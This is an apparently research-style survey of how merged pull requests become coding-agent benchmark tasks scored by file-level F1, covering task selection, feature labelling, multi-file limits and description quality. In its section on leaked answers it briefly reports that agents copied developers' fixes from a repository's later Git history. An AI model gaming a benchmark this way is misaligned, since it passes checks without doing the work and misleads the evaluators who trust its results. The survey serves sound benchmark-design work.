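# Evaluating coding agents on multi-file feature implementation in open-source repositories by F1 over modified files

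## How a merged pull request becomes a test for a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands. One way to test how well an agent handles real software is to give it a large open-source project as it stood before its developers added some feature, ask it to add that feature, and compare the result with the change the developers accepted. A very simple version of this test compares only which files each side changed. File-level F1 measures how much the two sets of files overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 1 when the agent and the developers changed exactly the same files, and 0 when they had no file in common.

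No single benchmark appears to use only feature requests, involve changes to several files, and score agents by F1 over modified files, so the evidence comes from similar benchmarks and studies. Some benchmarks mix features with bug fixes, some score by running tests, and in some studies the agent names the files it would change without editing any.

### From pull request to task

A repository holds a project's files and their history. A commit is a saved change to one or more files. Each commit has its own identifier, which a developer can use to check it out, returning the files to their state at that point. A diff lists the lines that differ between two commits, and a patch is a diff in a form that a program can apply to another copy of the code.

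Developers who want to add something to a project usually open a pull request, a proposal to merge their changes into the main code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, it includes the description, commits, automated check results, changed files and reviewers' comments in one place. If the maintainers agree, they merge the change. A merged pull request therefore contains most of what a test needs, including a description of what somebody wanted, the code before the change, and a later version that the maintainers accepted, which can serve as the model answer.

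In an invented example, a user of a command-line program that tracks household expenses opens an issue (a ticket that reports a bug or suggests an improvement) asking for a way to export the records as a spreadsheet file. A developer responds with a pull request titled "Add export command". It creates `commands/export.py`, which holds the new command, and a test file, `tests/test_export.py`. It also changes three existing files: `cli.py`, where the program registers its commands; `storage.py`, which gains a function for reading all records at once; and `docs/commands.md`, the manual. After a round of review, the maintainers merge the pull request.

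To turn a merged pull request into a task, an evaluator picks a base commit, the version of the repository from which the agent will start. *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (Fattha, Chua and colleagues, 2026) uses the commit immediately before the developers' change, so the agent starts from the same code they did. *A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead takes one snapshot of each repository and draws all its tasks from pull requests merged after the snapshot date. A single snapshot is less work to prepare, but the project may have changed before a later pull request, and the agent has to work without those changes.

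The next step is to write the task description. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used the issue text and any comments posted before the pull request's first commit, since later comments might give away the solution. For *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), people rewrote the source material into a problem statement, added a list of requirements and, where relevant, named the classes and functions that the tests expect. Sun and colleagues had a language model write the description from the pull request, at four levels of detail. A short version for the invented case would be "Add an `export` command that writes all recorded expenses to a CSV file."

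The evaluator also sets aside the answer, which is the change the developers merged. It is called the reference patch, or often the gold patch. Jimenez and colleagues split each pull request by file path. Changes to files whose path contains a word such as "test" go into a separate test patch, and everything else becomes the reference patch. In the export example, this leaves four files, which make up the reference file set.

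When the agent runs, a layer of software called the scaffold presents the tools to the model, manages its context and executes the actions it requests. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, distinguish the scaffold from the evaluation harness, which prepares the tasks, launches the agent and checks the outcome. The distinction matters because the same model can do better or worse under a different scaffold. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models under three scaffolds each, on 642 tasks that mix features with bug fixes. Across scaffolds, the share of tasks passing the tests varied by 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3 and by 7.5 for Inkling.

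When the agent stops, the evaluator takes a diff between the base commit and the agent's working copy. That diff is the agent's patch, and the files in it form the agent file set. In the evaluations by Fattha and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, the agents return a list of files instead of editing code, and that list is the agent file set.

### Two ways to score the result

Some scores come from running tests, small programs that call part of the code and check what it does. The new test in `tests/test_export.py` fails at the base commit, where no export command exists, and passes once the developers' change is applied. Evaluators call such a test fail-to-pass. The project's older tests, which check that the program still adds and deletes expenses correctly, pass both before and after the change and are called pass-to-pass. The agent does not see the new tests while it works, and the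 harness runs both groups on its finished patch. Under the definition on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, a task is resolved only if every test in both groups passes. The agent may solve the problem quite differently from the developers, as long as the tests pass. Shayanfar and colleagues caution that "resolved" does not show that maintainers would accept the patch.

The other family compares the agent's patch with the reference patch without executing any code. *SWE-RL* (2025) describes a training method that scores the similarity of the two patches as text sequences, from 0 to 1, and bases the model's reward on that score. File-level F1 is a coarser measure in the same family. It ignores what the agent wrote inside each file and combines the share of the agent's files that the developers also changed with the share of the developers' files that the agent also changed. An evaluator can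 use both families. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers several programming languages, reports both the resolved rate and how accurately agents located the faulty files.

SWE-bench set the pattern for the field in 2023. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the 11,407 that were merged, resolved an issue and touched test files. They then ran each candidate's tests before and after applying the reference patch. They dropped candidates that would not install or run, and those without a fail-to-pass test, meaning one that failed before the patch and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks, including both bug reports and feature requests. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them.

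Agents have since become far better at this kind of work. SWE-Bench Pro appeared in 2025 as a harder successor. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that by July 2026, pass rates on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In October 2026, Dan and colleagues released a repaired version of the public set with 642 tasks. Claude Opus 5, running in the Claude Code scaffold, resolves 99.4% of them.

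### Why tasks that span several files drew attention

Reference patches in the original SWE-bench change an average of 1.7 files, in repositories that average about 3,000 non-test files. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. Deng and colleagues counted 161 tasks in it that need only one or two changed lines. Fattha and colleagues found that 14.2% of its reference patches modify more than one file, and *Retrieval-Oriented Code Representations in Agentic Bug Localization* (2026) gives the same figure, 71 of 500.

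Deng and colleagues built SWE-Bench Pro to reflect industrial work, which they argued often means changing hundreds of lines across several files. They excluded edits of ten lines or fewer, and their reference patches average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Fattha and colleagues found that 85.6% of the 731 public tasks modify at least two files, roughly six times the share in SWE-bench Verified. That percentage is for the original public set, which Dan and colleagues later cut to 642 tasks.

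The difference is large for a score based on files. When the reference set contains one file, the agent either finds it or does not, and the score otherwise depends only on how many unneeded files it modified. A typical multi-file fix, as Fattha and colleagues describe it, involves a command-line entry point, the library behind it and sometimes the user documentation. The export command is similar, and an agent that finds two of its four files but misses the others receives partial credit.

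A task that changes several files can still be a bug fix, however. *One to More, More to One* (2026) classifies 47.3% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks as bug fixes, compared with 87.0% in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Bench Pro has much more feature work, but its overall score still combines features and bug fixes.

### What comparing files offers an evaluator

Scoring by tests requires getting old software to run. Jimenez and colleagues worked out by hand the Python version, dependencies and installation command for each release of each project, and the validation runs still eliminated about half of the candidates. For SWE-Bench Pro, professional engineers built container images in which each codebase and its tests would run. Deng and colleagues then ran the tests several times to find those that pass only intermittently, and had people check each remaining test for relevance. After release, 23 engineers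 spent 404 hours reviewing tasks for the repaired version, partly because of faults in the tests. Comparing files avoids this work because Git can restore the base commit and list the files the developers changed without compiling the project.

This advantage has shrunk somewhat. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) presents a pipeline that automatically builds the environments and filters the tasks. It produced 32,079 executable tasks from 3,617 repositories in 20 languages. Large-scale testing no longer requires engineers to prepare each project by hand. However, the pipeline still excludes projects it cannot install automatically, while a comparison of files would keep them.

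Scoring by modified files also requires no test suite. SWE-bench accepts only pull requests that change test files, so it would have excluded the export command's pull request if the developer had left out `tests/test_export.py`. The first round of filtering removed 88% of the pull requests that Jimenez and colleagues had collected, though some were removed because they were unmerged or had no linked issue. An evaluator who scores by files can use merged pull requests that have no tests, and can do so soon after the merge. Fattha and colleagues prepared 38 tasks from 2025 and 2026 for the automation tool Ansible, while SWE-Bench Pro has no Ansible tasks from those years. About two thirds of the 38, including all 19 from 2026, postdate the training data of Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model their study focuses on.

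The score works the same way for files in any programming language, or in plain English, because it compares only file paths. Running tests requires a separate setup for each language, and SWE-Bench Pro maintains one for Python, another for JavaScript and TypeScript, and another for Go. File comparison also covers changes that ordinary tests miss. An agent that forgets `docs/commands.md` loses credit, whereas the tests of the export command would pass with or without the manual page. However, the four published file-finding systems that Fattha and colleagues tested consider only Python files, so they could not identify the 18% of reference files that are of other types.

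File-level F1 also gives credit for partial agreement. Suppose an agent writes `commands/export.py`, extends `storage.py` and updates the manual, but never registers the command in `cli.py`. The fail-to-pass test fails, and the task counts as unresolved, just as if the agent had done nothing. File-level F1 is 0.86, because all three of the agent's files are right and one of the four reference files is missing. Graded scores can be informative where all-or-nothing scores tell us almost nothing. In an experiment in *SWE-RL*, a reward given only for exact matches with the reference patch still averaged about zero at the end of training, while a graded similarity reward improved the model's repairs more. That experiment compared the text of patches and used the score for training, so it supports partial credit in general more than it supports comparing sets of files. File-level F1 can also be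 high when the feature doesn't work, as with the export command, which no user can run.

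## What counts as a new feature spread across several files

The export command is an easy case because it lets users of the expense program export their records, which they could not do before. It fits the definition of a feature addition in *Doc2Feat-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which is a change that adds capabilities visible from outside the program or extends what it already does. One of the paper's examples is export to a new file format. The definition excludes bug fixes, performance tuning and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does).

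According to *RACE-Bench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the distinction matters because a feature request leaves the agent to infer the new behavior and decide how it should fit into the existing modules. In a bug fix, the agent has to restore the intended behavior, often starting from a failure that somebody has observed. Applying such a definition by hand to every pull request in dozens of projects is impractical, so benchmark builders replace it with rules that a program or a language model can check.

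### Sorting pull requests by their purpose

Jiang and colleagues rely on the developers' labels. Many projects publish release notes that mark each change as a feature, an enhancement or a bug fix, and 10 of the 12 projects in SWE-bench do so consistently enough to use. They used these notes to identify 3,263 pull requests. Of these, 1,571 changed source code, tests and documentation, and 634 of those remained after they ran the tests.

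Maintainers' labels also contain mistakes. Annotators reviewed 238 of the tasks and rejected 77 because the description was unclear. About 15 of those 77 turned out to be internal refactoring, optimization or deprecation. One was a scikit-learn entry marked "Enhancement" for a new private module that made a classifier faster but gave users nothing new to call.

The more common method is to have a language model read the description. Liu and colleagues started with 14,333 merged pull requests that had a linked issue and changed test files. They had DeepSeek label each one's purpose, rechecked the candidates by hand and kept 2,931 as new features. In a random sample of 100 labels, more than 99% were right. They then ran the tests and audited the annotations, which reduced the set to 528 tasks.

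Other labeling efforts agree less well. *RealSWE* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort tasks into bug fixes, feature requests and "other", and classified 86.4% of SWE-bench Verified and 56.5% of SWE-Bench Pro as bug fixes. The Verified figure nearly matches the one in *One to More, More to One*, but the Pro figure is nine percentage points above that paper's 47.3%, a gap of about 67 tasks. Reports of how agents do on "the features in SWE-Bench Pro" should therefore include which labels were used.

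### Sorting them by the shape of the code

*FEA-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a pull request if GPT-4o labels its purpose "new feature" and new components make up more than 25% of all edited lines. New components are functions and classes that exist only after the change, identified by parsing every Python file in the reference patch before and after it. The threshold is fairly low because a new function usually requires edits to the code around it. The benchmark excludes patches longer than 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and tasks whose tests still fail with the reference patch in place. This left 1,401 tasks from 83 repositories. On average, a task edits 2.62 files and 128.5 lines, of which 87.1 belong to new components.

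FeatBench has almost the opposite rule. Shayanfar and colleagues, who include its 156 tasks in their comparison, describe it as a selection of pull requests that modify existing functions without adding or deleting any. The export command adds at least two functions, so it would qualify for FEA-Bench but not for FeatBench. The reverse is true of a later change that lets the command accept a start date by editing only existing functions. A pull request could satisfy both rules only if its new components were classes without functions of their own.

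*FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cuts a feature out of a working repository instead of selecting pull requests.

1. They choose a test file that passes. They run it, and up to five other test files, while recording which functions call which. The result is a dependency graph with functions as its nodes.
2. A language model reads the chosen test file and separates the imported functions that the tests are meant to check from those that merely help to run them. Experts went through 605 import statements to check this step. The model found 89% of the functions they had picked, and 81% of its own picks were correct.
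3. Starting from those functions, a program works outward through the graph. It keeps every function that the other tests also use and marks the rest for removal. It stops when it runs out of functions or reaches a limit, set at random between 3,000 and 5,000 lines.
4. The program deletes the marked code. The other tests must still pass, the chosen test file must now fail, and restoring the code must make everything pass again.

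The method produced 3,825 coding environments. For the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues kept those with more than 100 lines of code to write, at least 10 tests of the missing feature, and a test file that first appeared after May 2022. That left 200 tasks from 24 repositories.

A file score would measure different things in FEA-Bench and FeatureBench. In FEA-Bench, the reference files are those that developers changed together, while in FeatureBench they are the files from which a program removed code that developers may have written years apart. FeatureBench's lists are long, averaging 15.7 files for tasks in which the agent works inside the remaining repository. In FeatureBench's harder level, the agent receives no repository and writes the functionality from scratch, so there are no existing files to find and file-level F1 has little meaning.

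### Whether one pull request is one feature

Zhou and colleagues ignore pull requests because, they argue, a complete feature often spans several of them, scattered over time with no label connecting them. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to recover such sequences. In their example, each of the three stages is a reasonable feature request, and so is the whole sequence. The first stage adds `app.run()`, which starts a run and returns its identifier. The second adds `app.runAndWait()`, which calls `app.run()` and waits for the run to finish. The third lets users upload files as input.

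Wang and colleagues find these sequences by building a graph of a project's commits, connecting those that share code elements, file history, references or imports. They use several search methods to propose chains of commits and a language model to check each chain against the source code, tests and diffs. They keep a chain only if every stage extends the same user-visible feature in a way that tests can observe. To create the agent's starting point, they remove the selected changes from the final version of the repository but leave unrelated development in place. They then restore the changes one stage at a time to produce a reference version for each stage.

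The finished benchmark, FeatureArc, has 73 tasks with a total of 263 stages, from 53 repositories in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. Each task has 2 to 10 stages, with an average of 3.6. Single-stage features could not qualify, so these numbers show that features can grow over several stages but not how often they do.

On average, 54.3% of the files that a later stage changes had already changed in an earlier one. An agent's F1 for the same work could therefore depend on whether the evaluator scores each stage separately, which counts a central file several times, or scores the finished feature, which counts it once.

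Some features span more than one repository. *WideSWE* (2026) started from 1,729,171 merged pull requests and found that 109,233 of them, about 6%, linked to another repository in the same family of projects. After filtering, it kept 132 groups whose linked changes together delivered one feature, and 60 whose changes fixed one bug. A file score computed on a single repository would cover only part of such a feature.

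The opposite mismatch also occurs, when a pull request contains more than the feature. Liu and colleagues rejected a candidate task from the mathematics library SymPy because its pull request changed both how derivatives are printed and how floating-point exponents are converted, and their annotations had missed the second change. Jiang and colleagues describe a change to the Python checker Pylint. The documentation describes only an optional warning for code that contains a `while` loop, but the pull request also rewrites `while` loops across Pylint's own codebase. Every file with a rewritten loop would enter the reference file set, although an agent that had read only the documentation would have no reason to edit most of them. About 12 of the 77 tasks rejected as unclear had this kind of mismatch.

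A pull request therefore groups changes that are reviewed together, and these only sometimes correspond to a single piece of functionality. It is still the most convenient unit for computing F1 over modified files, because the developers' changes already provide the list of files and evaluators don't have to reconstruct it.

### How different the selected changes are

Shayanfar and colleagues used 2,487 Python tasks to measure the effects of these rules. They compared FEA-Bench, FeatBench and FeatureBench with two collections made up mostly of bug fixes, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite. SWE-Gym Lite is a set of 230 tasks from a collection originally built for training agents. For each task, they computed seven indicators from the reference patch and the repository, and grouped them under Spread, Novelty and Centrality.

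Spread describes how a change is distributed, and has two indicators. The first is normalized entropy, which measures how evenly the edited lines fall across the files. If a patch changes n files, and p₁ to pₙ are the shares of the edited lines in each, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ) / log₂ n

Suppose a patch edits 100 lines in two files. If 90 of the lines are in one file and 10 in the other, H is (0.137 + 0.332) / 1, or about 0.47. If each file has 50, H is 1. A patch to a single file gets 0 by definition. Dividing by log₂ n makes patches of different sizes comparable, but a patch spread evenly over ten files then scores 1, the same as one spread evenly over two. Under file-level F1, missing the file with 10 edited lines lowers an agent's score as much as missing the file with 90.

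The second indicator of Spread is radius, the fraction of the repository's directories that lie on the path to a changed file. If the expense program has three directories, `commands`, `docs` and `tests`, the reference patch for the export command changes files in two of them and has a radius of 0.67. The same patch in a project with 300 directories would have a radius below 0.01.

Novelty is the number of added lines divided by the total number of added and deleted lines. A patch that only adds code scores 1, and one that replaces 20 lines with 20 others scores 0.5. The name is a little misleading, as Shayanfar and colleagues acknowledge, because an added comment counts as much as an added line of a new algorithm.

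Centrality combines four indicators of how important and how busy the affected code is:

- Fan-in is the affected modules' share of all the incoming imports in the repository, so it is high for code that many other modules use.
- Fan-out is the same share for outgoing imports.
- Churn is the fraction of the commits from the previous 180 days that touched at least one of the changed files.
- Mass is the changed functions' share of the repository's total code, weighted by size and complexity.

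To compare benchmarks, Shayanfar and colleagues reduced each heading to one number per task. They measured spread by radius alone because entropy is always zero for single-file patches, which make up most of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite. They then used a statistical procedure that puts benchmarks in separate groups only if the difference between them is both significant and reasonably large.

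Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three measures. On each measure, the five benchmarks fell into four groups, so only one pair shared a group, and the three feature benchmarks were never all in the same one. For Novelty, the balance of added and deleted lines, that pair was FeatBench and SWE-Gym Lite. On this measure, FeatBench resembled a collection of bug fixes more than it resembled the other two feature benchmarks.

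The benchmarks' construction rules plausibly explain these differences. FeatBench excludes new functions, so its patches rework existing lines and score low on Novelty. FeatureBench scores close to 1 on Novelty because its reference patches restore code that the builders had deleted, and about a third of the restored lines are comments and docstrings (descriptions written inside functions). FEA-Bench has the lowest Centrality, probably because a newly written function has little history and few other modules depend on it yet. But the benchmarks also use different repositories and give the agent different amounts of help, so this comparison can't show that any single rule causes the differences.

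### Where the rules disagree

Benchmarks treat borderline changes differently. For example, a pull request might add one new file of 99 lines and a single line elsewhere to register it, as many plug-ins and commands do. It changes two files, so it passes a simple test for a multi-file change, although its entropy is only 0.08. It suits FEA-Bench well if the new file consists mostly of functions, but FeatBench excludes it, and it would just miss FeatureBench's requirement of more than 100 lines. Features require new files fairly often. Jiang and colleagues found that 13.56% of their tasks do, compared with 1.70% in SWE-bench.

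Adding a feature flag, a setting that turns some behavior on or off, may mean adding an entry to a settings file and a short condition to existing functions in five other files. The change touches six files but adds no new function or class, so FEA-Bench excludes it and FeatBench can accept it. FeatureBench would probably never generate it, since its program removes whole functions and keeps any that other tests use. When developers later switch the flag on for everyone, users see a new feature, but the pull request may change one line in one file because earlier pull requests contain the implementation. A file score would then measure only how well the agent finds that file.

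Refactoring that prepares for a feature is harder to classify. In *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), a benchmark of large refactoring tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could give each task several labels, and 43.5% of the tasks were labeled "New Feature". Classifiers that allow one label per task can't record this overlap. When *RealSWE* offered "other" as a third option, only two of 1,231 tasks received that label, both pure refactoring.

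A rule about code can't reliably identify new features either. If a developer splits one long function into four shorter ones, the new functions could easily pass the 25% threshold. Li and colleagues found that their code rule let through pull requests with other purposes, so they added the model's label. If a pull request refactors thirty files and the feature needs only three of them, an agent that adds the feature without the refactor would have very low recall, the share of the reference files it changed.

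A feature whose changes are mostly documentation may not qualify for FEA-Bench. Suppose the export command needed 30 lines of new functions and 120 lines of manual. If the manual counts toward the total, new functions make up 20% of the edited lines, and the task fails FEA-Bench's threshold. Li and colleagues also instruct models not to bother editing documentation files, which usually end in `.md` or `.rst`. An evaluator who adds a file score to FEA-Bench should therefore remove those files from the reference set, or models will lose credit for following instructions. In Doc2Feat-Bench, the documentation change is the task description, so it cannot also be part of the answer.

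Liu and colleagues identify the necessary files by removing the changes to one file at a time from the reference patch and rerunning the tests. A file is necessary if a test fails without its changes. The remaining files, including documentation and changelogs, go into a separate category. For the export command, `cli.py`, `storage.py` and `commands/export.py` would be necessary and `docs/commands.md` would not. This is the most principled way of trimming a reference set among these benchmarks, but it requires a working test environment and misclassifies any necessary code file whose changes the tests don't exercise.

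### What a minimum or maximum number of files excludes

The minimum number of files that counts as "multi-file" greatly affects which pull requests a benchmark includes. According to *PR4Code* (2026), a dataset of pull requests from Java and Python projects, 75% of the Java pull requests and 70% of the Python ones change only one or two files. A benchmark that required at least three would therefore exclude most of what developers merge. The averages, 3.47 files for Java and 4.26 for Python, are misleading because a few pull requests change hundreds of files.

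A minimum number of files also excludes some substantial work. FeatureBench sets its minimum in lines instead, and its single-file tasks average 520 lines for the workflow library Metaflow and 232 for the plotting library Matplotlib. A two-file minimum would drop all of these tasks but keep a small plug-in whose registration line is in a second file.

A maximum file count excludes the tasks that edit the most files. In *SWE-rebench* (2025), a large collection of tasks drawn from GitHub issues, the median task edits 2 files, three quarters edit no more than 4, and 95% edit no more than 10, so a limit of ten files would remove at most 5% of the tasks. FEA-Bench Lite, a smaller version of FEA-Bench, leaves out tasks that have more than three code files, add classes, or need many separate edits. Its tasks edit 1.54 files on average, so a file score has hardly more to measure on a typical one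 than on a task from SWE-bench Verified.

The same limits would affect work that people do with coding agents very differently. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) builds tasks from recorded sessions instead of pull requests. The median task changes 8 files in one of its two collections and 9.5 in the other, and the largest task changes 201. A limit of nine files would discard half of the second collection.

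Whether a change meets a minimum number of files depends on which files are counted. *SWE-Journey* (2026) used the same method to recalculate the size of several benchmarks' reference patches, excluding test patches. It found 1.25 files for SWE-bench Verified, 5.07 for SWE-Bench Pro and 21.1 for SWE-EVO, a benchmark of longer software updates. Deng and colleagues had reported 4.1 for SWE-Bench Pro. The pull request for the export command changes five files, four if the test is excluded, and three if the manual is excluded too. Under a four-file minimum, it would qualify by the first two counts but not the third.

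## What makes a task self-contained

A task built from a pull request is self-contained if its description and the repository at the base commit contain everything the agent needs for the work that the evaluator will score. The agent usually has only these two sources, while the developers who wrote and reviewed the pull request could also draw on earlier discussions, linked documents and each other.

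### Enough for one score but not for another

A task description can give an agent enough information to do well on one score but not on another. The short description for the expense program is "Add an `export` command that writes all recorded expenses to a CSV file." An agent given only this sentence could explore the program and see that `cli.py` registers every command, `storage.py` reads the records and `docs/commands.md` has an entry for each existing command. It could therefore identify three of the four reference files.

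The tests may require much more than the task description states. Suppose `tests/test_export.py` calls a function named `export_records` and expects dates in the form 2026-03-01, but the description mentions neither. An agent that names its function `write_csv` then fails the test even if users can export their records. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the developers of the coding system Agentless inspected all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, and found that 10.0% lacked necessary information, such as required names or exact strings.

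An agent's choice of file name can also lower its file-level F1, but only for new files. If the reference solution adds `commands/export.py` and the agent calls its file `commands/csv_export.py` but gets the other three files right, its F1 is 0.75. Existing files don't cause this problem because the agent can see their paths.

A description can also give the agent enough information to pass the tests but not enough to determine which files count toward the file score. The tests would pass with or without a manual entry for this command, but if the manual covered only some of the existing commands, the agent couldn't know whether the developers had added one.

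*TestJack* (2026) gives an example of a task description that is sufficient for the official tests but not for an added one. Its method generates extra tests that the reference solution passes, to find behavior that a benchmark's official tests don't check. One audited task adds alerts to a program called Updo. Every audited solution passed the official tests, which check several details of a recovery alert but not its counter. All of them failed an extra test of the counter, because the prompt didn't specify how it should behave. DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 tasks whose authors wrote and reviewed the prompts themselves. In 29 of those tasks (25.7%), the prompt left out a requirement that most otherwise successful models skipped.

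### Missing information and leaked answers

In the terms of *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), a task description with too little information forces an agent into guesswork, while one with too much gives it spoilers. If scores rise when an evaluator adds detail to a description, the scores alone can't show whether the agent no longer has to guess or the new text gives away part of the answer.

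Missing information is common even in benchmarks that people have checked. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) notes that human screening for SWE-bench Verified removed 68.3% of the tasks in the annotated sample because of unclear descriptions, unfair tests or other problems. People added requirements and interfaces to SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI still estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of its tasks were broken. One of the four main faults was that prompts omitted something the hidden tests required and an agent could not reasonably infer.

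The solution to a task can leak through its description or through the repository. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found both problems in SWE-bench Verified. Some issues described the reference patch verbatim, including which files to change. In other cases, models searched the project's later Git history and copied the developers' fix. Evaluators can prevent this copying by removing later commits from the agent's copy of the repository, but they have to check the text of each task for leaks in the description.

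Pull request descriptions are more likely than issues to leak the solution, because developers write them with the finished code at hand, while users normally write issues before anyone has solved the problem. *SWE-rebench V2* used a language model to write 509 task descriptions from SWE-Bench Pro's pull requests, with instructions meant to prevent leaks. A second model compared these with the benchmark's own problem statements, requirements and interfaces. It labelled 23.0% as containing additional implementation details and 2.4% as explicitly giving away the solution. The comparison doesn't count details that the official material also reveals, such as the interfaces.

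Some information in a task description is harmless when tests score the agent's work but leaks part of the answer when file-level F1 is the score. For example, "Extend `storage.py` with a function that returns all records" saves the agent some searching, but the agent still has to write a function that passes the tests. Under file-level F1, the same sentence gives away one of the four correct files. Real requests often contain such clues. In *Gotta catch 'em all! Towards File Localisation from Issues at Large* (2025), which covers new features as well as bugs, issues with more identifiers and file names almost always led to better file localization, although the effect depended strongly on the project.

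### Filtering out incomplete descriptions

The simplest filter is a minimum length. *PR4Code*, with 13,339 pull requests from 1,055 repositories, requires at least 100 characters in the title and body combined. *PR4Code* also reports on a random sample of 300 closed pull requests, drawn without any of its text filters. Of these, 27% had fewer than 100 characters and 19% had no body.

Length is a crude measure of completeness. The title "Add export command" and the one-sentence description of the export feature total 90 characters and would fail a length check, even though an agent could work out most of the reference files from them. A description can also pass because it contains a project's standard checklist. Checklists appear in 57% of the descriptions in PR4Code.

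PR4Code's other text filters select pull requests by the kind of work. A pull request must contain a word such as "add", "implement" or "fix", and its branch name must contain a word such as "feature" or "fix". PR4Code checked 888 uses of these words in the titles and bodies of 300 pull requests and found that 78.49% matched what the developer was doing. "Refactor" matched 94% of the time, but "merge" only 39%. Even if every word matched, the filters would identify only the kind of change, not whether the description is complete.

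Together, these filters appear to favor smaller changes. The median pull request in PR4Code changes 28 lines in two files, compared with 95.5 lines in three files in the random sample. Descriptions are similar in length, with medians of 683.5 characters in PR4Code and 661 in the sample. Since PR4Code applies several rules at once, the comparison can't show which rules removed the larger changes. An evaluator who wants features that span several files should check for this effect, since those pull requests are the most likely to be removed.

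PR4Code also selects pull requests that are closed, which on GitHub includes those that maintainers rejected or developers abandoned. It treats closed pull requests as completed work and does not report how many were merged. *FormulaCode* (2026), a benchmark of performance improvements, requires a closed status and a valid merge date. Anyone using PR4Code to build tasks scored on modified files should also require a merge date, because otherwise the reference file set may come from a change that was never merged.

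### Descriptions that depend on links

A long description may still link to essential information instead of including it. In PR4Code, 53% of the pull request descriptions contain at least one link or reference, close to the 55% in the random sample. Dropping these pull requests would leave 6,276 of the 13,339.

Many of these links are easy to replace. About 27% of the descriptions contain a phrase such as "Fixes #120", which GitHub uses to close the issue when the pull request is merged. An evaluator can copy the text of that issue into the task. A design document behind a login is harder to replace, and a web page may have changed since the developers read it. Removing every description with a link would bias the sample toward changes that needed little discussion and probably exclude many of the larger features.

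*SWE-rebench V2* labels tasks with external links so that users can decide whether to exclude them. It also labels tasks whose tests require names that the description omits and tasks whose tests are tied too closely to unrelated code. In a comparison of flagged and unflagged tasks of similar size, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28% of the unflagged tasks within three attempts and 8% of the flagged ones. The tasks include both features and bug fixes, and solutions were scored by tests. The gap shows how much filtering out flagged tasks can raise a benchmark's scores without any change in the agent.

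Another option is to accept only pull requests with a linked issue, which provides a description that someone usually wrote before the solution existed. Of the 8.6 million pull requests with tests that SWE-rebench V2 collected, only 805,598, or about 9%, had a linked issue. This requirement would exclude features that maintainers planned among themselves and never filed as an issue.

Evaluators can also ask a language model whether each description is clear enough. In *SWE-rebench V2*, three models judge every issue, and a task stays only if all three rate it adequate, which reduced 41,349 tasks to 33,049. To choose the prompt, *SWE-rebench V2* compared a model's judgments with human ratings of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. With the selected prompt, 83% of the descriptions the model flagged were underspecified according to the human annotators, but it caught only 10% of all the underspecified ones.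 Using three judges should catch more, but a description that passes may still have gaps.

A small experiment with PR4Code illustrates how hard it can be to tell a poor task description from a weak agent. A multi-step coding system based on DeepSeek-R1 8B, a small open model, received the titles and bodies of ten Java pull requests, chosen because they changed at most three files and had usable tests. Six of the ten patches compiled, and four of those passed the tests. Three of the patches that failed were nearly identical to the developers' own code. The experiment shows that PR4Code can supply working tasks, but not whether the six failures came from missing information or from the model. It also provides little evidence about larger features, because no pull request changed more than three files.

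### Pull requests that depend on other work

A task description can be clear and still assume code that the agent doesn't have. Suppose one developer adds a function for reading all records, and another writes an export command that calls it before the maintainers merge the first change. If the evaluator uses a base commit without that function, the agent has to write both. An evaluator can catch many such cases by checking that the reference patch applies cleanly to the base commit.

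Excluding these pull requests makes the tasks cleaner but removes a normal part of software development. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026) tests agents on queues of pull requests, some of which depend on others, conflict with them, or make sense only as a group. The agent has to decide which ones can safely be merged and in what order, which a benchmark of isolated pull requests doesn't test.

*WEAVE* (2026) keeps the dependencies by combining related pull requests into one task. Each task contains two to eight pull requests, with an average of 4.91. *WEAVE* removes all of the selected changes from the repository while trying to leave unrelated work in place. Construction eliminates about 35% of the candidates, and the risk of conflicts grows with the amount of unrelated development between the first and last pull requests. The median task with eight pull requests spans about two and a half months.

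Combining pull requests can also repair a task's description. For *WideSWE*, reviewers read the discussions linked to related changes in several repositories to determine whether they serve a single request. If they do, the reviewers combine the requirements into one task. This keeps features that a simple filter would drop. However, it requires people to read the discussions, and it gives the agent a clearer request than the developers received.

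### Supplying the names that tests expect

Feature requests have a particular problem with hidden tests, because the functions that the tests call do not exist yet. *AInsteinBench* (2025), a set of 244 tasks from six scientific software projects, describes such features as "near impossible" for agents when the request omits the new functions' signatures. A signature gives a function's name and parameters. Most of the tasks taken from pull requests are bug fixes, but the builders did not want to discard the features among them. They add interface hints in three steps:

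1. They extract the new functions and classes from the reference patch, with their parameters and types.
2. They keep only those that the tests use.
3. They add the location, signature, inputs and outputs of each one to the description.

Experts then check whether an agent could infer the expected behavior from the description and the repository alone. They drop tasks that remain ambiguous.

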